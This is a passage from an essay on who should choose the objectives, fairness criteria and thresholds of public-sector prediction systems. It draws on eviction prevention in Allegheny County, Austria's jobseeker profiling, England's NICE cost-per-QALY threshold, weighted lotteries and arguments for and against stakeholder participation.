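The researchers then compared two improvements, contacting another 10% of jobseekers and explaining another 10% of the variation. With the trained model, contacting more jobseekers generally reached more of the long-term unemployed, and the advantage was greatest when few could be contacted to begin with. In their mathematical analysis, better prediction matters most either when the model explains almost nothing, or when it is almost perfect and about as many people can be contacted as are in need. They also tried a much simpler model, a decision tree that fits on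 a sheet of paper. With it, the share of the long-term unemployed who were identified fell by between 1% and 8%.

These results are a good reason not to treat prediction as the main problem by default, but they don't show that a public body should always buy more places. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues assume that contacting someone unnecessarily does no harm. They also leave it to the planner to work out the costs, and contacting another 10% of a country's jobseekers could cost far more than adding a new source of data to the model.

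In Allegheny County, prediction seems to be a bigger obstacle than limited resources. The county chose 100 people because it could help that many each month. According to Vajiac and colleagues, about 75 people in each group facing eviction became homeless within a year, so 100 places would have been enough for all of them if the county had known who they were. The best models found 22% of them on average.

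Even there, the size of the programme could have been changed. Data-Smart City Solutions, a Harvard website about city government, reports that the county began the project in 2023 knowing that its existing money for preventing evictions was running out. The county's chief analytics officer, Katy Collins, asked how to target "limited rental assistance dollars" at those who would benefit most. That was a sensible question for her to ask, but somebody else had to decide whether to replace the money, and no ranking of tenants could settle that. This is the best reason for regarding the choice of *k* as political, as De Unánue and Sobrino do. A team that treats the budget as fixed may spend months finding a few more people who need help, while nobody asks whether the city could help more of them.

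### Austria's three groups of jobseekers

An organisation with limited resources can concentrate on people in the middle of a risk ranking instead of those most at risk. Austria's public employment service, the AMS, planned to do this. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* reports that in October 2018 the AMS announced a system that would sort jobseekers into three groups by their predicted chances of finding work.

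Eppel, Huemer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Profiling as a Targeting Tool*, give the cut-offs and the support planned for each group.

| Group | Predicted chance of unsubsidised work | Planned support |
|---|---|---|
| High | At least 66% for three months' work in the next seven months | Little, as most would find work anyway |
| Medium | Everyone else | Intensive advice and full access to training and job subsidies |
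| Low | Below 25% for six months' work in the next 24 months | Mainly cheaper counselling from outside organisations |

Some jobseekers were exempt from the cut-offs. Those aged 18 to 24 who would have been in the low group went into the medium one instead, because an earlier political promise in Austria guarantees training to people under 25.

The AMS thought that people in the low group were too far from employment to benefit much from costly programmes, so the same money would achieve more in the medium group. Eppel and colleagues tested this factual claim. They reconstructed the algorithm, used it to sort people who had been unemployed between 2014 and 2017, and compared those who had joined a programme with similar people who had not, following both sets of people for up to five years.

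Wage subsidies and temporary jobs in public or non-profit organisations helped the low group more than the medium group. The results for training were mixed, and only one type, courses the AMS bought from outside providers, might have worked better if the money had moved to the medium group. Eppel and colleagues concluded that the plan would not have produced the efficiency gains the AMS expected. Their study was not a randomised trial, so people who joined the programmes may have differed from the others in unrecorded ways. They also had to use cut-offs of 55% and 30% to get groups of about the right size. Still, the study is much better evidence than the AMS had when it made the plan.

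The case counts against leaving such a choice entirely to either side. The AMS and the labour ministry had the authority to decide, and both approved a system whose main assumption nobody had tested. But if the evaluation had found that the programmes worked less well for the low group, that finding alone could not have settled the matter. Somebody would still have had to decide whether to give up some efficiency to help the people with the worst prospects. Most other countries use such predictions to identify people at high risk of long-term unemployment early and give them more help.

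The AMS planned to introduce the system nationwide in 2021, but Austria's data protection authority banned it in August 2020. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) explains that the Federal Administrative Court ruled for the AMS on 1 September 2025 because advisers could overrule the algorithm and made the final decision. The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool* reports that the AMS had had to delete everything in autumn 2020, and that its head, Johannes Kopf, said it would not revive the project. The five-year dispute was about the system's legal basis and whether the advisers or the algorithm made the decisions, neither of which required a court to decide whether 25% was a sensible cut-off.

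### The price that NICE puts on a year of health

England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) sets a different kind of threshold, unrelated to machine learning. There are unusually good records of where the number came from and who changed it. NICE advises which new medicines the National Health Service (NHS) should pay for, and the NHS must normally fund those that NICE recommends. NICE measures a medicine's benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year of life in perfect health, or an equivalent combination of longer life and better health.

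NICE compares each new medicine's cost per QALY with a threshold. Medicines arrive one at a time, so it cannot rank every possible treatment and fund them in order until the money runs out. The housing office could also turn its budget into a cut-off. Seeing tenants with a risk above 50% would mean seeing the same 100 people as taking the top *k* from its list.

NICE formally adopted a cost-effectiveness threshold range of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY in 2004, and only its board could change it. The Department of Health and Social Care's *NICE cost effectiveness threshold regulations* (2025) says the range reflected patterns in NICE's past decisions and calls it a pragmatic compromise between affordability and access.

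If the NHS has a fixed budget and wants to produce as much health as possible, analysts can estimate the right threshold. Paying for a new medicine leaves less money for other care, so the medicine should produce at least as many QALYs as that care would have. *Avoiding opportunity cost neglect in cost-effectiveness analysis for health technology assessment* cites an estimate by Claxton, Martin and colleagues that the NHS gained one QALY for every £12,936 it spent at the margin in 2008–09, or 773 QALYs for every £10 million. Spending £10 million on a new medicine at £30,000 per QALY, the top of NICE's old range, gains 333 QALYs, so on this estimate it would cause a net loss of about 440 QALYs.

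Claxton and colleagues obtained the figure by comparing spending and death rates between local health bodies across England. OHE, a health economics research organisation, published a critique that disputes the figure but accepts that the threshold should equal what the NHS gives up at the margin. This is a factual disagreement between experts, which a public vote would not help to resolve. The health department has used a similar figure, £15,000 per QALY, in its impact assessments.

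Yet the government moved the threshold in the opposite direction, announcing on 1 December 2025 a rise to between £25,000 and £35,000, which is now in force. NICE (2025) expected to recommend three to five more medicines a year as a result, on top of about 70. The government's stated reasons included support for the pharmaceutical industry as well as patients' health. The rise was also linked to a trade deal with the United States. OHE's *NICE’s new cost-effectiveness threshold* explains that Britain agreed to spend more on medicines in return for at least three years without American tariffs on its pharmaceutical exports.

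When ministers announced the rise, they had no power to set the threshold, so they changed the regulations in March 2026. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) calls the threshold "a matter of public policy" that depends on how much of the health budget should go to new treatments. NICE still chooses its other methods and judges each medicine independently. Its chief executive, Samantha Roberts, accepted this division of responsibility, saying that in a tax-funded service the government should decide the level of health spending.

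Analysts can inform the threshold by estimating how much health a medicine produces and how much the NHS gives up to pay for it. But somebody else has to decide whether to accept a loss of health in exchange for investment or lower tariffs, and whether a QALY should count for more for some patients than for others. NICE already applies a much higher threshold, £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY, to treatments for very rare diseases.

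Giving the choice to ministers did not make it a well-informed public choice, though. Of the 203 people and organisations that responded to the government's consultation, 76% opposed letting NICE change its procedures without consultation when ministers set a new threshold. The government went ahead, arguing that consultation would undermine the principle that elected ministers should decide. Parallel Parliament's *Drugs* (2026) reproduces a written answer in which a health minister, Zubir Ahmed, said there were no plans to publish the impact assessment or the modelling behind the rise, because the information was commercially sensitive. The public can therefore hold ministers responsible for the new threshold only without knowing what they expected to give up for it.

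### Drawing lots for scarce places

People on either side of each of these thresholds get very different results. The tenant ranked 100th gets an appointment and the one ranked 101st does not, although their risks may be almost the same. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) argue in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* that it is often fairer to leave such choices partly to chance.

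The argument starts from the philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness. A person has a claim to a good if fairness gives a reason why they should have it, such as need or merit. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, giving it to one outright overrides the other's claim, while drawing lots at least gives both a chance. Broome adds that if equal claims require equal chances, it is implausible that a slightly weaker claim requires none. So people with stronger claims should have better chances, but weaker claims should still count for something.

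A weighted lottery meets both conditions. The organisation fills its places one at a time, and each remaining person's chance of getting the next place is proportional to the strength of their claim. If the housing office did this and treated each tenant's risk as the strength of their claim, a tenant with an 80% risk would have about a 36% chance of an appointment, and a tenant with a 7% risk about a 4% chance.

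The obvious objection to the weighted lottery is that it helps fewer people in need. It would reach about 39 of the tenants who are going to lose their homes, compared with 70 if the office went down the list. An equal lottery would reach only 20. In Allegheny County, an equal lottery would find about two people who went on to become homeless, compared with about 20 using the model, and the county would find it hard to justify this as fair to the other 18.

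Jain and colleagues also argue for lotteries on the grounds that nobody knows exactly how strong each person's claim is. The records may leave out something important, and equally accurate models can score the same person differently. On its own, this uncertainty doesn't justify a lottery. A calibrated risk of 30% already accounts for it, and selecting people in order of risk still reaches the most true cases on average. The argument is much stronger when the model can't separate people. If two equally accurate models would each pick a different group of tenants, drawing lots between the groups doesn't reduce accuracy, and neither group loses out merely because of which model the technical staff happened to keep.

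Their strongest argument concerns several organisations that use the same score. They note that over 60% of the Fortune 100 companies buy hiring tools from the same vendor, so one low score could shut an applicant out of many jobs. Suppose three charities each have 100 places and all use the housing office's list. If each charity works down the list from the top, the same 100 tenants each get three offers, and the charities reach 70 true cases between them. If each holds its own weighted lottery, they reach about 89, so here the lotteries are better for need as well as fairness. But if the charities coordinated to help each of the top 300 tenants once, they would reach 135, so a lottery is only the second-best remedy.

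The office could also limit the lottery to the people near the cut-off. Suppose it gave 50 appointments to the 50 tenants at highest risk and drew lots for the other 50 among the next 150. It would reach about 63 true cases, only seven fewer than if it gave all the appointments to the 100 tenants at highest risk. Each of the 150 tenants in the lottery would have a one-in-three chance, whereas a strict ranking would accept the 100th tenant and turn away the 101st. This would not fully satisfy Broome's conditions, because the remaining 800 tenants would have no chance of an appointment, and 90 of them are going to lose their homes.

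## Who the stakeholders are and why they should decide

The claim that stakeholders should choose a system's objectives, fairness criteria and thresholds is hard to judge until we know which people it means.

### Four meanings of "stakeholder"

People use the word for at least four groups.

| Stakeholder | Housing office | Zacatecas prosecutor's office |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning institution | The office's managers | The attorney general and senior officials |
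| Front-line workers | Advisers | Prosecutors who handle new complaints |
| Affected people | Tenants and landlords | Victims and people accused of crimes |
| Citizens, through their representatives | Voters and the city council | Voters and the state legislature |

If the stakeholder is the commissioning institution, the claim that stakeholders should decide means little more than that a contractor should build what the client asks for. A bank that told its technical staff to approve fewer loans would satisfy it, whatever the applicants thought. If the stakeholders are front-line workers, the claim is mainly a defence of professional judgement. If they are citizens acting through representatives, it describes ordinary democratic government and resembles Berk's view that competing goals should be balanced through legal and legislative channels. The claim is much more demanding if the stakeholders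 are the affected people, because public bodies would have to share power with tenants, defendants and welfare recipients.

The groups can overlap. De Unánue and Sobrino mention systems that score police officers for their risk of an adverse incident, to change how officers and their supervisors behave. The officers are both front-line workers and affected people, because the scores are about them. Residents whom a dangerous officer might hurt are also affected, and they may well want a lower cut-off than officers do.

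De Unánue and Sobrino do not define "stakeholder". They count a model as good if it produces "the effects its institution intends", and they want technical staff to stay in contact with "the governance structure". Both phrases suggest that they mean the commissioning institution. But they also call whose wishes should count a political question, and an institution can't settle that just by announcing what it intends.

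They open with the example of a prosecutor's office and cite the system in Zacatecas. Sobrino and colleagues developed it with the office, and the state's attorney general co-wrote their paper. The design fits the office's needs. Each month the office receives about 1,831 new cases, closes 746 and resolves another 217 by other means, such as settlements. The planned trial will measure how many cases end and how quickly.

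A victim may care more about whether anybody investigates. A falsely accused person may want a quick end to the case, while a guilty one may hope that it stays at the bottom of the ranking until the legal time limit runs out. By a rough estimate, 32% of the 1,000 lowest-ranked cases may already have passed that limit. Sobrino and colleagues checked how the list treats different municipalities and types of crime, and prosecutors can ignore it. But the paper doesn't describe victims or accused people having any part in choosing the target. The project therefore already follows the twelfth thesis if "stakeholder" means the institution, but not if it means the people whom the office prosecutes or protects.

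Even the institution may not have a single view. Unai Fischer-Abaigar, who co-wrote the study of German jobseekers, said in an interview with the Munich machine-learning research centre MCML (2025) that public institutions rarely have clear, measurable goals and that their objectives are often "fuzzy or contested". A data scientist who asks the housing office what it wants may get one answer from the finance director and another from the advisers. Deciding who speaks for the office is also a political choice, and the data scientist may end up making it.

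### Legitimacy, and Wong's case for democratising fairness

The legitimacy argument has two premises. Anyone who holds significant power over other people owes them a say in how to use it. Whoever sets a predictive system's objective and fairness criterion holds such power. So the people subject to the system should have a say in choosing both.

Wong, in *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), applies this reasoning to fairness criteria. Wong criticizes the "technical view", on which researchers take some definition of fairness as given and build it into an algorithm with as little loss of accuracy as possible. This would be reasonable if people agreed on the definition, but they don't, and the impossibility results mean that whichever definition researchers pick, somebody can object on the basis of another. Wong also argues against taking the definition from anti-discrimination law,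 because algorithms can disadvantage groups that no such law protects and because laws change slowly.

Every criterion favours some people over others, so Wong asks how the people who choose one could justify it to those who lose. One view in moral philosophy is that, other things being equal, it is wrong to impose a significant risk on people without their consent. Taken literally, this would stop the housing office from allocating any appointments, because giving out 100 leaves 900 tenants without one, and each of them could refuse consent. Wong acknowledges doubts about applying consent to such decisions and turns to a procedure that people could accept even when they dislike its result.

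Norman Daniels and James Sabin designed the procedure for health systems that can't pay for every treatment. Wong adapts its four conditions to algorithms:

1. **Publicity.** The decision-makers publish their choice and their reasons. Wong adds that they must explain in plain language what the algorithm will do and which groups stand to gain or lose.
2. **Relevance.** The reasons must be ones that fair-minded people, looking for terms they can all accept, would regard as relevant.
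3. **Revision and appeals.** People can challenge the choice, and the decision-makers can revise it when new evidence or arguments appear.
4. **Regulation.** A public body makes sure that the decision-makers meet the other three conditions.

To meet the publicity condition, the housing office would have to tell residents that it ranks tenants by their risk of a court order, and that this leaves out people who move out before their case reaches court. Under the relevance condition, a tenant could object to that omission, but could not object only because another rule would put them on the list. These standards are fairly demanding. British ministers gave reasons for raising the NICE threshold but withheld the modelling of its effects, so they would probably fail Wong's version of the publicity condition.

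The relevance condition has attracted the most criticism, because Daniels and Sabin never say exactly who counts as fair-minded. Wong draws on a replacement by the philosopher Gabriele Badano, under which decision-makers choose the option that is most acceptable to the people who find it least acceptable. This protects people with a lot to lose. A tenant who loses a home has a stronger complaint than a landlord who waits another month for rent, however many landlords there are. But the rule is much less helpful in choosing between tenants. Whether the office misses 130 true cases or 160, the worst-off person is somebody who lost a home without getting an appointment, so the strongest complaint is the same, even though most people would think the extra 30 homes mattered.

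Wong's procedure also does not fully match the paper's title, because its four conditions restrict how decision-makers choose without settling who they are. A housing official could publish reasons, consult tenants, hear appeals, answer to a regulator and still make the final choice alone. The general argument has a similar weakness, since "a say" could mean a vote on the fairness criterion or a vote in the next city election. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, who opposes calls to democratise AI, thinks existing democratic institutions already provide much of what supporters want.

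### What affected people know

Another argument for participation is that it leads to better choices. Choosing well requires knowing the consequences, and participation lets affected people point out some that designers miss. Lin (2024), in *“Democratizing AI” and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice*, gives a version of this argument about AI governance. People with different experiences notice different risks, so a varied group may come up with better principles than a technology company on its own.

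For example, a tenant at the housing office might explain that many families leave after a threatening letter and never appear in court records, which matters when choosing the target variable. An adviser might know that a missed benefit claim takes an hour to put right but a dispute over repairs takes weeks, which affects how much work an appointment creates. The training data may not include either fact.

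But affected people can't see every problem with a system. Patients could have told the makers of the cost-predicting health program how hard it was to get to a clinic, but none of them could have discovered the program's racial bias from their own experience.

The main weakness of this argument is that people's knowledge is a reason to consult them, but not necessarily to give them power. If the office could learn just as much from interviews, the argument would not require giving tenants a vote. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) make the related criticism, in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, that someone who supports participation only because it improves results must be willing to drop it if another method improves them more.

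### Somebody who must answer for the choice

The accountability argument starts from the premise that people who exercise public power must be able to defend their decisions to the public and face consequences if the defence is poor. Voters can remove a council that spends too little on housing advice, but they can't remove the data scientist who set the error-cost ratio, and they probably don't know that a data scientist set it. Such choices should therefore be made by someone who is accountable to the public for them.

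Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, holds that decision-makers owe justifications to the people their systems make decisions about. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, asks what such a justification must cover, and finds that most methods for explaining algorithms explain the wrong thing. One popular method tells people what they would have to change to get a different decision. A tenant might learn that owing another £200 would have put them on the list, but not why the office predicts court orders or why it has only 100 appointments. Another method discloses how the model works, but few people can interpret the details, so the public comes to depend on experts.

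Pamuk wants officials to justify the whole system, including why it optimises a particular measure, how well it does so, and how it distributes benefits and burdens across society. Citizens would then judge the system as "co-principals", the people in whose name the government set it up, and not merely as its subjects. Binns's standard for justification is an appeal to values that nobody could reasonably reject. Pamuk thinks this leaves citizens too passive, and expects officials to give partisan reasons and citizens to dispute them, as in the rest of politics.

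This is a good argument against leaving the choices with technical staff by default, but a weaker one for giving them to affected people. A minister who made the choice alone and defended it afterwards would satisfy it, and tenants in arrears are no more answerable to the public than data scientists are. Elections are also a poor way to hold anyone responsible for one setting in one program, since few people will choose a councillor because of an error-cost ratio. An official may also be answerable for a system without understanding it. Pamuk notes that governments often rely on outside experts to explain these systems, many of whom work for the companies that designed them.

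### Freedom from domination and oppression

Wielinga and Buijsman draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young's account of justice for a reason to include affected people that would hold even if including them did not improve the results. Young describes two main forms of injustice, domination and oppression. Domination exists when institutions prevent people from helping to determine their own actions or the conditions in which they act. Oppression exists when institutions prevent people from developing their abilities, or from expressing their experience where others will listen.

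The argument runs as follows:

1. A just society lets people take part in deciding the conditions in which they act.
2. Some AI systems shape those conditions to a large extent.
3. If the people under such a system have no control over those who build or use it, the system dominates them.
4. They should therefore share in controlling it.

Wielinga and Buijsman's examples include government systems that look for welfare fraud. They cite research on Dutch municipalities in which civil servants, rather than elected politicians, decided to develop algorithms. They accept that if an elected government had ordered a system, it would not dominate citizens, at least not the groups who had a part in electing that government. The system could still oppress a minority whose views nobody took seriously. They therefore ask that affected groups, especially oppressed ones, be represented and that decision-makers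 give those groups' views due weight. They don't think a majority vote is enough, because the majority can outvote the people who most need protection.

Wielinga and Buijsman support this with psychological evidence that people care about how an authority treats them, not only about what they get. In an experiment by Lee and colleagues (2019), participants did not think a division of goods was fairer after being told how an algorithm had made it. They did think it was fairer after their groups could discuss and change it, even though 80% of the groups left it as it was. Wielinga and Buijsman take this as a sign that people value having a voice. They admit that participants may instead have found, by trying alternatives, that the division was already good. The experiment also measured whether people thought the procedure was fair, not whether it was fair. An agency could exploit the effect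 by offering people a choice it expected them not to use.

The argument's main difficulty is deciding how much influence amounts to domination, which Wielinga and Buijsman say Young leaves somewhat open. A score that helps to keep someone in jail surely counts as domination. An offer of free advice from the housing office probably doesn't, although which list the office chooses can affect whether somebody keeps a home. If any significant effect on people's options counted, the argument would also cover bus timetables and school holidays.

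Including people can also exploit them. Wielinga and Buijsman warn that a committee may use the knowledge of disadvantaged people mainly for the benefit of the organisation that invited them. They suggest paying participants, recording what they say so that others can check whether it had any effect, and involving them more in governing a system than in designing it. They recognise that some people who claim unemployment benefits may be too ill to take part, and that an invitation from the agency that pays those benefits may not feel optional.

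### Where to draw the boundary

If the city accepts some of these arguments and wants to hold a vote, it first has to decide who can vote, and it can't settle that by the same vote. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. Under the **all-affected principle**, everyone whose interests a decision significantly affects should have a part in making it. Under the **all-subjected principle**, only people whom the decision-making body can force to comply should have a part. The two principles give very different answers for the housing office.

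| Group | Affected by the choice of list? | Forced to comply by the city? |
|---|---|---|
| Tenants in arrears | Yes, it determines who gets help | No, they can decline an appointment |
| Landlords | Yes, advisers may ask them to wait for rent | No, unless the city can order a delay |
| Taxpayers | Yes, they pay for the advisers | Yes, they must pay tax |
| People missing from the data, such as lodgers without a contract | Yes, they have no chance of an appointment | No |

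Under the all-subjected principle, then, taxpayers may vote as taxpayers, but tenants have no claim based on being in arrears, which is an odd result for a programme that exists to help them. The principle works better for courts and prosecutors, whose decisions people have to obey. Even there, it favours the accused over the victim, who may be just as concerned about what happens to the case.

The all-affected principle gives tenants a say, but it is hard to limit who else gets one. Whether a tenant keeps a flat also affects the family that would have moved in next, the neighbours and the nearest homeless shelter. Lin observes that for AI in general the principle would include almost everyone, and treats it as an aspiration rather than a rule anyone could follow exactly.

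Defining stakeholders as the people affected is also partly circular. Lodgers are affected by the choice of target only if the office could have chosen a target that included them, such as any use of a shelter. Somebody therefore has to list the options before anyone can list the people affected. If technical staff draw up the options from existing records, they will tend to overlook people missing from those records. The office would have to look for those people in other ways, perhaps through hostels and charities.

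Weighting votes by what people stand to lose would give a tenant facing eviction more influence than a taxpayer who might save a few pence. But to set the weights, someone would have to compare a lost home with a wasted hour of an adviser's time, which is one of the value judgements the vote was meant to settle.

Using the ordinary electorate avoids these calculations but leaves some people out. In March 2025 the US State Department announced that it would use AI to search foreign students' social media for support for terrorist groups, and would revoke the visas of students the AI identified. Pamuk reports that news organisations counted 1,400 revocations in the first month and a half. The students were subject to the decision, but as foreign nationals they could not vote to hold the government responsible. Leaving the choice to "citizens through their representatives" would therefore have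 excluded them.

### Deciding or being heard

A landlord and a tenant both have a stake in the housing office's list, and each has a reason to skew it. A landlord would like the advisers to see tenants who could soon pay what they owe, while a tenant with large debts would like them to see the people in the deepest trouble. Courts let people with a stake in a case give evidence but don't let them sit on the jury.

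The fairness example shows what could happen if the interested parties decided. One way of dividing the appointments was better for the northern district and the other for the southern. If all 1,000 tenants voted for whichever gave their own district more, they would tie 500 to 500. Letting landlords vote would break the tie in favour of whichever district they preferred. The outcome would depend on who could vote and where the landlords owned property, and hardly at all on which idea of fairness was better.

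Interested parties are even less suited to choosing *k*, because all 1,000 tenants could gain from more advisers while the rest of the city would pay most of the cost. Tenants are much better placed to judge how bad it is to lose a home, because some of them have lost one. Their testimony should strongly influence the error-cost ratio, even if someone else sets the final figure.

Stakeholders can be heard and still have very little influence, though. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), which is typical of the more modest proposals, recommends input from stakeholders and subject experts so that a model's design fits the aims of public policy. *Achievement and Fragility of Long-term Equitability* (2022) goes further and puts people's views into the objective function. One term represents what a funding agency wants, and another represents how dissatisfied each community is compared with its neighbours.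 Technical staff would estimate this dissatisfaction from surveys or other feedback. The paper also says that whoever designs the objective function has the power to decide. By that standard the communities still lack that power, since they supply data for a formula that somebody else wrote and weighted.

Another option is to let people with no special stake decide after hearing from those who have one. In 2023 the campaign group Connected by Data brought together 11 randomly selected members of the British public, who learned about AI governance and proposed actions for industry, academia and government. Davies and Tennison (2025), in *The Participatory Turn*, regard this as evidence that ordinary people can contribute quickly and well, though they concede that such projects have stayed at the margins. They define participation as having "an informed, meaningful, and powerful say", but a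 panel that can only make proposals does not have a powerful say. Official bodies can lack power too. Amsterdam's Participation Council, which advises the city on behalf of welfare recipients, could object to a screening model but not veto it.

It is reasonable to give stakeholders more than a chance to comment but less than a veto. They can claim a hearing, a published answer to their objections and a way to appeal. Where their interests conflict, the final choice is safer with a body that answers to all of them, such as the city council. Where only one group bears the consequences, that group can decide. Tenants, for example, can choose to have their appointments by phone without consulting landlords.

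### Companies and public agencies

The boundary problem takes another form in companies, because they have members of their own. In *The boundary problem of democratising AI in the workplace* (2026), the political theorist William Chan argues that companies may deny outsiders an equal say in researching and designing AI products, and on the internal bodies that oversee them. A company's decisions may affect outsiders, but outsiders don't take its orders or share its employees' common culture and interests. Chan also doubts that giving outsiders equal power would lead to better decisions. Companies can still ask outsiders for their opinions, and Chan doesn't object to their having a modest influence.

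This argument is persuasive about who should count as a member of a company, but less so about who should choose the objective of a program that judges other people. Employees of a hiring-software company take orders from its managers, but job applicants are harmed by the program's errors. The employees' shared interest in sales may even make things worse. Chan recognises that staff might unanimously support a harmful practice, and proposes giving employees more power over their managers and elected governments more power over technology companies. Applicants would then have a say as citizens, through the law, rather than by taking part in the design.

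Wong also relies on public regulation, since companies answer directly to their shareholders and only indirectly to anyone else. In practice, voluntary participation has given outsiders little control. Lin cites a survey of AI companies' laboratories that found participation was piecemeal and gave participants no decision-making power. Lin also warns of "democracy washing", in which a company uses the language of democracy to discourage scrutiny of its actions.

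How much say outsiders deserve depends partly on whether they can go elsewhere. Someone who dislikes a shop's recommendations can use another shop, so the comparison with breakfast cereal is somewhat reasonable there. It is much weaker when many large employers buy hiring tools from the same vendor. Similarly, Wielinga and Buijsman consider search engines and social media almost impossible for many people to avoid.

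Chan's reasons for excluding outsiders do not apply to a public agency. Residents pay for it, many of its decisions bind them, and they elect the people who oversee it, so the legitimacy and accountability arguments are strongest there. But public agencies often buy their systems from companies. When a court uses COMPAS, the company's staff have already chosen the score's target and risk bands. Judges, defendants and voters are outsiders to that company. Their representatives can decide whether to buy the program and how to use it, but they can choose the target only if they commission a new system.

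## The case for leaving the choices to experts, with replies

Some people who reject the claim that stakeholders should choose would rather have experts make the choices. Others are content with elected governments and the officials who answer to them, and object only to involving large numbers of people directly. An argument for one position can count against the other. For example, if citizens know too little to pick a fairness criterion, they may also know too little to pick the councillors who would pick it.

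### Two kinds of opponent

Few authors defend rule by experts outright, and those who come closest rarely mean technical staff. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, ask who should decide which values an AI system follows. They call an approach "epistocratic" if it takes the answer from moral theories or from specialists in them, and "democratic" if it takes the answer from the people affected. One epistocratic proposal they cite, by Riesen and Boespflug, would anchor AI in moral expertise. A council that followed such a proposal would ask a moral philosopher rather than a programmer for its error-cost ratio.

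Other authors care only about results. Wielinga and Buijsman report that Holm (2023) takes accuracy and fairness to fully account for whether an algorithm for referral decisions is legitimate. They put Corbett-Davies and colleagues in the same group, because those researchers judge a system by its benefit to society. On either view, who chose the settings doesn't matter if the results are good. Experts may therefore choose, but so may a panel of tenants if it gets better results. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also describe design choices as policy choices, so it would be a mistake to count them as supporters of leaving those choices to technical staff.

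Leaving these choices to experts is probably more common than the published arguments for it suggest. Davies and Tennison observe that people rarely argue loudly against democratising AI. Instead, organisations set participation aside because they consider it too slow, complex or costly, or because they give too much weight to technical expertise.

The best-known critic of wide participation is Himmelreich (2022), who objects in *Against “Democratizing AI”* to the demand that more people take a direct part in more decisions about AI. Himmelreich does not oppose democratic control, and concludes that governments should instead make their administrative and executive branches more democratic. Schuster and Kilov (2025) take a similar position in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*. They want AI to be democratically legitimate, but favour indirect oversight because they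 worry that wide participation would be expensive and cumbersome and would burden the people taking part.

### Whether outsiders understand the metrics

The most direct argument for experts is that other people do not understand the options. *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (Saha, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) tested this in two online surveys of adults recruited to resemble the American population. Participants read about someone, such as a manager making job offers, who had to follow a fairness rule, and answered nine questions about what the rule required.

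The first survey had 147 participants and used the simplest rule, equal selection rates. They got an average of 6.2 questions right, an error rate of 31%. The second had 349 participants and randomly assigned each of them one of four rules: equal selection rates, equal false positive rates, equal false negative rates, or both error rates equal. After the researchers dropped questions that worked badly, the average score was 53%, an error rate of 47%. Most of the original questions had only two possible answers, so guessing alone would have got about half of those right.

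Participants had the most trouble with equal false negative rates, scoring 11 percentage points lower than on equal selection rates. In hiring, this rule concerns qualified candidates who do not get an offer, and several participants couldn't see why a manager would turn such people down. Participants with a degree scored 14 points higher than those who had not finished high school.

Two further results are more worrying for anyone planning a public vote. In the second survey, people's confidence that they understood the rule was unrelated to their scores, so a panel might not know when it needed help. People who understood less also tended to object less. In the first survey, participants who disagreed with the rule averaged 7.0 correct answers, against 5.5 for those who agreed. The same tendency appeared in the second survey but was very weak. A panel's approval of a fairness criterion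 is therefore poor evidence that the criterion is acceptable, unless someone has checked that the panel understood it.

These are good reasons not to put fairness criteria to an online poll, but they don't show that outsiders can't choose. Participants in the second survey spent an average of 16 minutes on it, alone and unable to ask questions. The questionnaire may also have caused some of the errors. For the rule about false negatives, people's answers to one question were only weakly related to their answers to the others, which suggests that the questions did not all measure the same thing. In the first survey, 57 of 146 people said they relied wholly or partly on their own ideas of fairness instead of the rule, and they scored much lower than the rest. Saha and colleagues think these people had misunderstood the rule, since participants who disliked the rule were more likely to apply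 it as instructed.

The surveys also had no comparison group of judges, housing officials or data scientists, so they can't show how much better a professional would do. Technical training doesn't guarantee a well-chosen metric. Accuracy was the most common measure in the machine-learning papers that Flores and colleagues reviewed, although an error that wastes an appointment lowers accuracy as much as one that leads to the loss of a home.

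Choosing between outcomes takes less skill than applying a formula. The housing office could ask residents whether a tenant in trouble should have the same chance of help in both districts, or whether each district should get the same number of appointments. Residents could have a sensible opinion on that without knowing the term "false negative rate". The office would still depend on technical staff to describe the options honestly, and a slanted description could decide the result.

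### Technical and moral questions that depend on each other

Even outsiders who understand every metric may choose badly, because whether a choice is good can depend on facts about the data that only the system's builders know. In *What is civic participation in artificial intelligence?*, a review that began with over 3,000 articles, Sieber, Brandusescu and colleagues (2024) name three obstacles to meaningful involvement: AI is opaque, it keeps changing, and it takes a lot of resources. Jeffrey's division of labour, in which one person supplies the probabilities and another the values, works only if the two can be determined separately.

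Value judgements cannot always be separated from technical ones. Suppose the city council tells the housing office to give tenants in trouble an equal chance of help in both districts. The technical staff give the north 60 appointments and the south 40, and according to the records the office then reaches 35% of cases in each district, including 28 of 80 in the south. But the records include only court orders. If another 40 tenants in the south leave home after a threatening letter, and the model identifies none of them, the office is really reaching 28 of 120 southern tenants, or 23%. The council's value judgement was reasonable, but tenants in the two districts do not have the equal chance of help it asked for.

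A data scientist who worked only from the records would have made the same mistake, but a tenant or an adviser might have spotted it. The example therefore supports having people with different knowledge work together, probably over several rounds, as each learns what the others' answers imply.

Supporters of expert choice can fairly answer that it is easier for a data scientist to interview ten tenants than for ten tenants to learn statistics, so the experts could collect the information they need and then decide. That is a good argument for consulting tenants instead of giving them the whole job. But the data scientist would not learn from the interviews how many appointments to move from the north to the south, which is still a judgement about what the city owes each district.

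Steingrüber and Baum divide such a decision into finding the reasons that bear on it, judging how strong each reason is, and combining them into a verdict. The same people need not do all three. For example, the public could supply the reasons and experts could add any that it had missed. Moral and technical questions affect one another, but one group does not have to answer them all.

### Consistency and self-interest

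Trained professionals might also be more consistent. One panel of residents might decide that missing a tenant is twice as bad as wasting an appointment, and the next might decide it is four times as bad, which would change the ideal list from 200 names to 400. Researchers have found that people's stated preferences can be unstable even when the panel stays the same.

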